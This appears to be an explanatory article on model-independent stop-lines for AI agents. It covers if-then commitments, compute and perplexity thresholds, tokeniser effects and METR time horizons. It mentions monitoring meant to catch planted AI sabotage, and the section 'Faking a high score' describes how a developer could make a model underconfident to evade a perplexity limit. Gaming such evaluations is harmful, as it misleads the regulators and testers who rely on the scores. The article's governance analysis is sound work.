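# Model-independent stop-lines for autonomous AI agents and how they are set

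## What a stop-line is and when it applies to any model

A stop-line is a condition, written down in advance, at which work on an AI system must halt until the developer meets a stated requirement. The systems here are agents, which are AI models joined to software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. They can write and run code, browse the web or work on a project for hours unsupervised. A stop-line is model-independent when anyone with access can measure the same condition in the same way on any developer's system.

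The term is not yet standard. Companies and researchers speak of red lines, capability thresholds, tripwires and if-then commitments, all of which overlap with a stop-line without quite matching it. A complete stop-line has five parts:

1. A measured quantity, such as the share of a set of tasks that the agent completes.
2. A trigger level, the value of the quantity at which work halts. It lies short of the danger level, the value at which the risk itself becomes unacceptable.
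3. A rule of evidence, which settles how many tests, by whom and with what certainty, count as reaching the level.
4. An action that must follow, such as an end to further training.
5. An unlock condition, which is what someone must show before the work resumes.

If a stop-line lacks only a rule of evidence, and an agent scores above the level on one test and below it on the next, the developer and its critics can both claim to be following the stop-line. If it lacks only an unlock condition, the halt either lasts forever or ends whenever the developer decides it should.

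### Red lines, thresholds, tripwires and if-then commitments

The term "red line" came to AI from arms control and humanitarian law. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines rest on the claim that some risks call for a ban rather than careful management. A red line in this strict sense has no conditions for lifting it. For example, nobody expects the ban on landmines to lapse once a state has shown that it can lay them responsibly. AI researchers use the term more loosely. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and defined a red line for them as a limit that "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments". This definition does not specify what the response should be or when it could end.

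Company safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will handle severe risks, usually call a stop-line a "threshold". The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI companies, distinguishes thresholds by what they are based on. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A risk threshold caps the estimated likelihood and size of harm, much as aviation regulators cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A capability threshold is based on something the model can do, such as give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. For an outcome threshold, the developer names an intolerable result and testers check whether the model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it. Capability thresholds are the most common because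 testers can measure capability more easily than risk, and capability is more closely linked to harm than compute is. But the Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Capability X is called the tripwire. In Karnofsky's example, it is the ability to advise a malicious novice so well that the novice has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has that ability may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from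 it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

Much of the scheme's appeal is political. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can both agree to the scheme, because the sceptic expects it to require little beyond the tests. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability altogether, and that the scheme suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

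An if-then commitment doesn't interrupt work if the mitigations are ready when the capability arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a blunter version, in which reaching the capability halts development or deployment until the mitigations are in place. A stop-line is closest to this version, but it also specifies the measurement.

Companies published the first stop-line policies late in 2023. The term "if-then commitment" goes back to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called for such commitments as a stopgap until regulators could set standards for every developer. By September 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one. Each framework had its own thresholds, and *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities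 for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) observed that none came with an explanation of how the company had chosen them. The campaign behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines then called for common lines, and during 2026 the companies did too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing developers by how well their models predict text. On 30 November, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI's chief executive and president called for safeguards before AI crosses each of a series of thresholds. Agreement on a number still seems some way off. When companies that had signed a White House accord on AI met officials on 3 December, the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* concerned auditors, board reviews and internal controls.

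A stop-line also differs from an off-switch, which shuts down a system that is already running, whereas a stop-line binds the people who are building one. A misbehaving agent may have to be switched off even if it is far from any stop-line, and a developer may have to stop training an agent that has never misbehaved. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes several legal provisions for off-switches: the EU AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, Korean law provides for emergency shutdown, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act. Of the forty governance instruments the paper surveys, seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none gives a complete account of when operation may resume. Software engineers use "stopping" more narrowly still. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava,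 2026), it means ending an agent's cycle of drafting and criticism on a single task.

### Model, agent and harness

A model is a trained network that takes in text and produces more text. The harness is the software around the model, which supplies tools, memory and instructions. The agent that acts is the two together. Bengio and colleagues give the early example of GPT-4, which was not an autonomous system but which people quickly adapted to browse the web, design and execute chemistry experiments, and operate other software, including other AI models. Testing the model alone would have been a poor guide to what it could do with these additions.

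Results also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers make to draw out a system's full ability. The Carnegie Endowment paper warns that a model may seem to lack a tripwire capability and then show it when someone prompts it differently, fine-tunes it (trains it a little further on chosen examples) or gives it more tools. Karnofsky proposes giving the testing to people with long experience of getting strong performance out of models, and allowing them the time and resources they need. A score therefore depends on the model, the harness and the amount of effort together. If a stop-line specifies only the model, the developer is free to choose the harness and the effort.

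### Four tests of model independence

Whether a stop-line applies to any model depends partly on its baseline. A line defined against a developer's own earlier models falls in a different place for each developer, so a model-independent line can't be defined that way. OpenAI's framework treats self-improvement as critical partly by reference to how fast the company can repeat a "generational" step, such as the one from o1 to o3. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, another LessWrong post, objects that the framework has no working definition of such a step and no metric for when two releases are equivalent. Karnofsky uses the same baseline for every developer in one form of his tripwire for AI research, which is a dramatic acceleration over the pace of capability improvements in 2022–2024, a period of rapid progress with good data. "Dramatic" still needs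 a number, but the same number would apply across the field.

Every system must also get the same test, harness and elicitation effort. Company tripwires of 2024 contained phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", and Karnofsky pointed out how much room these leave over what to test. He proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. One example is testing whether the model can take an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A common harness makes scores comparable, but it may suit one model and hamper another, and a developer may privately run its agent in a better one. A sensible rule would probably fix both a common harness and the number of expert hours allowed for adapting it to each system.

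An outsider must be able to repeat the measurement, which requires access to the system and the tasks. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require on-site access for external auditors, including permission to fine-tune, from the start of a model's development. Outside evaluation has been uneven in practice. The *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* post notes that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. Publishing the tasks would make the measurement easy to repeat, but the results would soon be worthless, because a model whose training data included the solutions may pass from memory. The tasks must therefore be kept secret from developers but available to more than one tester. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for a common halt, includes a version in which a single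 auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom pause if any model fails. This would hold every developer to the same procedure, though a second auditor would still have to be able to reproduce the result.

Finally, the developer must take the action even if it no longer wants to when the time comes. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework let the company decide case by case which mitigations suited each capability level. Escape clauses give developers discretion less obviously, by letting them drop a commitment if a rival that ignores such limits is close to building something more capable. The Carnegie Endowment paper defends these clauses in early voluntary commitments because careful developers may otherwise fall behind careless ones. The defence is reasonable, but the line stays model-independent only if an outside body decides whether the rival is close, so that every developer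 faces the same rule. A developer that makes this judgement itself can drop the commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

### Three invented lines

The numbers in the following examples are for illustration only. Here is a line that passes:

> A developer halts further training of an agent when two accredited testers each find that the agent completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. Each tester uses the sealed task set, the common harness and 200 hours of tuning. The halt lasts until both testers confirm that the developer's monitoring catches 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage.

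This stop-line is based on a share of tasks, which are measured by human working time rather than by an earlier model's performance. The trigger level is one half, and two testers must agree that it has been reached. The halt and the condition for ending it are both explicit. None of these terms depends on who built the agent.

Now change the baseline:

> Two accredited testers compare an agent with its developer's previous agent, using the same task set, harness and tuning. If both find that the new agent completes twice as many tasks, the developer halts further training until both testers have approved its monitoring.

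Suppose a stop-line requires a developer to halt training when its new agent completes at least twice as many tasks as its previous one. If one company's previous agent completed 10 tasks and its rival's completed 40, the company must halt at 20 and the rival at 80. An agent that completes 60 tasks would therefore halt the weaker developer but not the stronger one. A developer can also avoid the line by improving its agents in small steps. If its successive agents complete 10, 15, 22, 33 and 49 tasks, none doubles the one before, so training never halts even though the number of completed tasks has grown almost fivefold. A newcomer with no previous agent has no stop-line.

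Discretion can undo a line whose measurement is beyond reproach:

> When two accredited testers, using the same task set, harness and tuning, find that an agent completes half of the 40-hour tasks, its developer reviews the finding. The developer pauses training if it considers its safeguards inadequate.

Two developers with identical agents and identical scores could do opposite things here, and both would have kept to the rule.

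A line that passes all four tests is not necessarily a good one. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were divided over red lines, though the 25 interviewees, out of 182 people invited, were not a random sample, so the split is weak evidence about researchers in general. One of them, a forecaster, raised an objection that does not depend on how many share it: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. The 40-hour line above is open to this objection because it tests whether an agent can finish a week's work, and the harm that people fear might follow has to be inferred. Limit evals narrow the gap by testing for something as close to the feared act as safety permits. They take more resources, however, and success in a controlled setting is still not the same as harm in the world.

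The main advantage of a concrete line is that people who distrust one another can check it. Another interviewee, who used to work at a frontier company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". When the developer profits from continuing, a crude rule that outsiders can apply may well be more useful than a fine judgement that only the developer can make. Some interviewees preferred mandatory reporting to fixed limits. The two overlap, because a line that outsiders can measure already requires much of the disclosure these interviewees wanted.

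### Why a line tied to a name lapses

An agent keeps changing after its developer has named it. Some of the change comes from more training. A language model's first and largest round of training, on a large body of text, produces the base model, and later rounds shape it for particular kinds of work. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi concluded from figures OpenAI published in 2026 that the company's base models differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. thezvi attributed nearly all the progress in between to later training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Better tools can extend what an agent does without any training. Longer unsupervised runs give the agent more chances to recover from its mistakes, and more time to do damage before a person looks.

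A model's name does not show any of this. Perez recounts that Anthropic released one model under two names in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A stop-line that named only Fable 5 would have missed the more dangerous release of the same network. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and treat a changed system as the same one, because a developer can retrain a model or give it a new harness without renaming it.

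A favourable test result also goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system which lacked a capability under test may show it in a slightly different setting or after further enhancement. A model-independent line must therefore be tied to the measured condition and require a new measurement after every substantial change to the agent's training, its tools or how long it may run alone. The line must also define "substantial", or the developer will decide when to measure.

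## Lines on training compute and prediction error

Before training a model, a developer can work out how much computation the training will need, and at any point during training, engineers can measure how well the model predicts text. Both quantities can be known before anyone gives the model tools or lets it act, so a stop-line on either could halt work on a dangerous agent before the agent exists. Neither quantity is dangerous in itself, so the usefulness of such a line depends on how closely the quantity is related to what the finished agent can do.

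### Counting compute

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, where a parameter is an adjustable number in the network and a token is a word or piece of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector can check this figure against the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, without testing the model.

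That example falls just short of the best-known compute threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce any systemic risks, but may continue training and selling it. The developer may also contest the presumption. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would instead ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and have inspectors monitor those above 10²² FLOP.

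Both thresholds are the same for every developer, but they permit more capable models over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves after two years what once took 9 × 10²⁵. To keep permitting only the original level of performance, regulators would have to lower that threshold to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as low as the treaty's ban. The ban would also become less strict, since in a little over two years a permitted run of just under 10²⁴ FLOP would produce as good a model as 10²⁵ did at the outset.

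An efficiency gain of threefold a year is near the middle of the published estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-modelling performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This equals a gain of 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

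| Efficiency gain per year | What 10²⁵ FLOP is worth after two years | Number that would hold the line in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 4-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| 5.3-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²³ |

A regulator could lower the threshold on a schedule, but the schedule would be hard to choose. As the last column shows, the right threshold after two years is almost nine times as high at the slow end of the range as at the fast end. These estimates also predate 2026, when progress at OpenAI seems to have sped up. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's prediction error fell much faster that year, which the company attributed mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. If better methods account for much of the fall, the older estimates of progress are now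 too low.

The draft treaty deals with drift by also restricting research that would make training more efficient. The alternative is to measure what the training achieved instead of what went into it. In a personal comment quoted by thezvi, an employee of the testing organisation METR who posts as Tenobrus preferred prediction error to compute because gains in compute efficiency appear to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

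### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model reads a text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Testers score it on the probability it gave to the token that actually came. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

> cross-entropy = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N
>
> perplexity = e^(cross-entropy)

Cross-entropy is therefore the same as log-perplexity. It is measured in nats here because the logarithms are natural. Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77, so the perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15. On average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.15 equally likely options. *Evaluation*, a technical tutorial, uses a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. A model that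 has learned nothing and guesses blindly among them has a perplexity of exactly 248,320 and a cross-entropy of about 12.4 nats.

### The argument from compression

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Jakub Pachocki wrote for OpenAI and published on 22 November 2026, starts from the fact that a good predictor is also a good compressor. Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model. If the model gives the next token a probability of one half, the sender needs one bit to convey it. A probability of one quarter takes two bits, and a probability of p takes −log₂ p bits. A text that the model predicts well therefore compresses to a small file. Understanding how a proof or program works helps in predicting its next line, so a model that compresses a huge and varied body of text must have learned a great deal about what the text describes.

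Pachocki divides AI development into two stages. First, engineers use a large computer to train the compressor, or base model. Then they draw out its latent abilities by prompting it, fine-tuning it or rewarding it for success at tasks. He thinks the intelligence comes mainly from the first stage, where new abilities emerge that nobody can easily predict, and he sees the second as targeted elicitation. If he is right, one number describes the common source of a very wide range of abilities.

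Perplexity also stays useful for longer than a benchmark. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the benchmarks from GPT-2's time, and most modern benchmarks would be pointless to run on GPT-2. Pachocki adds that perplexity works regardless of how much of the research AI is doing. Most measures of runaway AI progress track how far AI has replaced human researchers, which is hard to define, whereas perplexity reflects the improvement whether humans or AI made it.

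OpenAI takes its measurements on held-out data, meaning text kept out of the training set. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the data as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code. OpenAI was testing models on its own code before the proposal. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the GPT-4.5 team relied on the company's code repository because a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen the public test questions or close variants of them.

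On this snapshot, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, later reported in a comment quoted by thezvi that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scores 0.819 on OpenAI's data. He called this the same ballpark as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
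| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.27 | None given |
| OpenAI models below 0.8 | under 0.80 | under 2.23 | Transformative results in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

On OpenAI's graph, as thezvi reads it, scores stayed flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and scores were much lower by GPT-6.2 and lower again for OpenAI's next internal model.

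Pachocki cites mathematics as evidence that a small change in the score can matter a great deal. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it moved to a model scoring about 0.76, answers to questions its mathematicians had long thought about began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in deep learning research, where simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years. He expects that AI could produce many advances in training methods in quick succession as soon as 2027. He also expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, a drop from 0.76 about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI does not know what these abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

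Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone, and further limits would follow the first. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he sets no first limit and no date. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities will appear, not a proposed trigger level. The proposal has a quantity to measure, an action and the outline of an unlock condition, but it still needs a trigger level, a rule of evidence and other signatories. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer agreeing to it in the post or in TechCrunch's report.

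### Scores per token and scores per byte

A limit of 0.70 nats per token would not mean the same thing at two companies, because each company's software cuts text into tokens in its own way. Take a passage of 1,000 bytes, which is about 1,000 characters of English. Developer A's tokeniser cuts it into 250 tokens, and A's model averages 0.80 nats on each. Developer B's tokeniser cuts it into 200 longer tokens, and B's model averages 0.95. B looks worse. But a longer token contains more text and is harder to guess, so the fair comparison is the error on the whole passage:

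> bits per byte = (tokens × nats per token) / (ln 2 × bytes)
>
> A: (250 × 0.80) / (0.693 × 1,000) = 0.289
>
> B: (200 × 0.95) / (0.693 × 1,000) = 0.274

B's model is the better predictor, but under a shared limit of 0.85 nats per token, A would have to halt while B carried on. A developer could even move away from the limit, without weakening its model, by switching to a tokeniser with longer tokens.

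Measures that count the whole text, such as bits per byte, avoid this problem. In *Quantifying LLM Base Model Quality through Compression*, rlrs uses the size of the compressed text as a percentage of the original, which gives 3.6% for A and 3.4% for B. Testers can already run such comparisons wherever the model weights are public. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* scores base models from different developers on the same collection of code, scientific papers, news and fiction. Lower scores are better, and Google's gemma-4-31B averages 6.291 while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base averages 6.522.

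Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because it uses the same tokeniser and had permission to use the same data. Suleyman called this a special case, and suggested that companies will need bits per byte and different test sets to compare models more widely. thezvi doesn't mind if the numbers don't match across companies at first, because the trend in scores within one family of models is already informative. That trend is enough for tracking progress, but a limit that applies to every company needs a shared unit from the start.

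### Whose text to test on

Even with a common unit, prediction error depends heavily on the choice of text. The *Evaluation* tutorial gives GPT-3's perplexity as 20.50 on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and 1.92 on LAMBADA, where the model sees a few examples and then guesses the last word of a passage. The natural logarithms of these are 3.02 and 0.65. So on LAMBADA, a model from 2020 was already below the window in which OpenAI expects new transformative abilities.

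Pachocki says that differences between developers' test and training data weaken the metric. He argues in Mint's *Explained* that developers who commit to transparency can find transferable ways to compare base models. Results from public models give this some support. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* scored 19 public models on nine datasets in three groups: web text, code and miscellaneous material. Scores on the three groups correlated strongly, although individual datasets agreed less consistently. An average over many sources is therefore a safer basis for a limit than any single dataset.

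OpenAI's code snapshot would be an awkward choice for the whole industry, because OpenAI's own models may predict code in the company's style better than a rival's models do. If so, an equally able rival would get a higher score and could train for longer before reaching the limit. An outside body could avoid this by assembling its own text from many sources and keeping it secret, but it would also need access to each base model, which developers seldom release. Anthropic had not published its scores by the end of November. thezvi suggests securities law may be part of the reason, since the company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December.

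### The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, yet their base models score almost the same. The measurement may be at fault. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact. He has also objected that a test on code favours recent models, because developers train them more heavily on code. That would make the steep drop in 2026 look like more general progress than it was. thezvi doubts that the shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data.

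Ivanov's findings answer part of Ord's objection. Among public models, the main result changed little whether the scores came from code or web text. But none of the 19 models was OpenAI's, and Ivanov tested them on text written after they had all finished training, whereas OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot. Programmers copy and adapt old code, so a newer model may have trained on close variants of the test passages even if engineers excluded the passages themselves. OpenAI could check this by rescoring its old and new models on recent code.

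The tokeniser may also have distorted the graph, this time by hiding progress. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, and thezvi relays a concern that the published series may not correct for the change. If the new tokeniser cuts the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a later model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, and a flat line of scores per token would hide a real improvement of about 5%. Publishing the series in bits per byte would resolve this uncertainty.

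Another possibility is that the flat stretch is real and the progress came from elsewhere, as thezvi concluded. This seems the most likely explanation, since nobody disputes that reasoning models improved greatly over the period. If so, the measurement was accurate but is a poor basis for a limit, because a regulator who watched only base-model scores between 2023 and late 2025 would have missed most of the progress.

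### What a lower score predicts

Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Google DeepMind researchers say in the PYMNTS article that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. A model can become very good at predicting text that contains errors. Pachocki argues that the metric still matters because further progress on it can be expected to bring entirely new abilities. This loose link between perplexity and ability is enough for a stop-line, which is meant to mark when a model has become capable enough to worry about, whether or not its answers are true.

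The connection is hard to turn into a number, however. The commentator Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, and Pachocki says that this was not clear in advance. thezvi questions whether the lower score caused the mathematical results. As scores improved, later training also improved and spending on running models grew, so these other changes might account for much of the breakthrough at 0.76. One test would be to give base models with different scores the same later training and the same running budget, then check whether those with lower scores are better at mathematics. Without such a test, a limit at 0.70 is a precaution based on a handful of past jumps.

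The lowest cross-entropy a model could reach on OpenAI's code is also unknown. It is above zero because even a perfect predictor could not foresee some parts of a text, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable. Cross-entropy is the sum of this inherent randomness and the model's avoidable error. If the randomness accounts for 0.60 nats, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 0.06 of its remaining 0.16 nats of avoidable error, or 38%. If it accounts for 0.30, the same step removes only 13%.

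Pachocki expects that as models' prediction error nears its floor, it will fall more slowly and each small drop will bring a larger gain in intelligence. He is probably right, but this makes limits harder to set, because successive limits would have to lie closer and closer together until the gap between two of them was no larger than the test's measurement error. This would happen sooner with a small set of held-out data.

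### Faking a high score

Every method so far assumes that developers want a low score, as they do today. Under a limit, a developer close to the line would want a high score. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how to get one. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A single Z in the test text therefore makes the model's perplexity infinite, however capable the model is. A developer could also raise the score more subtly by training the model to be slightly underconfident in all its predictions.

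Testers who have the weights could probably undo the simpler tricks by briefly training the model on similar text before scoring it. This is elicitation applied to a base model, and a limit would have to allow for it and also define what counts as the base model. Pachocki acknowledges that advances in method can blur the boundary between training phases. A developer could exploit this by submitting an early version for testing and moving the rest of its text training into a phase that the limit doesn't cover.

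### Progress that the score leaves out

The most serious objection is that perplexity does not measure capabilities gained after the base model is finished. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increases what the model can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Pachocki lists this among the metric's weaknesses. His proposal accounts for it only by also basing the limits on "other measurements", which he has not yet specified.

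Ivanov estimates that a perplexity limit would miss 52% of progress in AI capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that uses the base model's log-perplexity and the release date to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, the index rises by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best public models overall.

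If that held everywhere, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of AI progress. The best public models would gain 13.8 points in two years under the limit, slightly more than they now gain in one. The sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading closed models. The result also comes from a period when developers were free to improve their base models. Under a limit, they would move money and researchers into later training and longer reasoning, so progress could well be faster than 52% of the current rate.

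The capability that a fixed perplexity limit allows therefore changes over time, as it does under a fixed compute limit, but for fewer reasons. A better training method lets a developer build a stronger base model under the same compute limit, but under a perplexity limit it only lets the developer reach the limit with less compute. Neither limit accounts for what later training, tools and longer reasoning add, which only a test of the finished agent can measure.

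## Lines on how much work an agent can do

The best-known test of finished agents is the time horizon, which the testing organisation METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR tests the model together with its harness, so the result includes gains from later training, tools and longer reasoning, which a perplexity limit misses.

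### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR takes tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST and adds a set of shorter ones. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

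The agent makes six separate attempts at each task. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task and b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. If the fitted curve has h = 12 hours and b = 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a 3-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 3 hours. Its chance of success on a 48-hour task is 20%.

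The 50% success rate is an average over many tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't show how long an agent can run unsupervised, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A long task must also be a single piece of work, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

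Human working time suits a common line because it doesn't depend on a developer's tokeniser or choice of earlier model to compare against. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The measure also puts several generations of models on one scale. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists values from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

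However, the unit depends on which people METR times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the sample is very small and biased. If those people had taken twice as long, every horizon would double, and agents would reach a 40-hour line one doubling earlier. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its testers know less about each task than a professional knows about their own job. But leaving out failed attempts may shorten its times for the hardest tasks.

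Errors of this kind affect all developers alike, but they can change when the tasks change. In January, METR (2026) switched to a new task suite and new testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. A stop-line should still specify the suite version and its human completion times, and include a method for converting horizon estimates when a new version comes out.

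### Readings near the top of the scale

Testers need tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks that it completes to locate its horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little evidence to set an upper limit on the estimate, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nobody could have used that suite to apply a 40-hour stop-line with any confidence.

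METR extended its tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models and concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the human times for the longest new tasks are estimates.

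Agents did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

Real research is also harder for agents than METR's main tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's suite, although the tasks and the ways of judging success differ. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such company data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research, and that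 the gap is growing.

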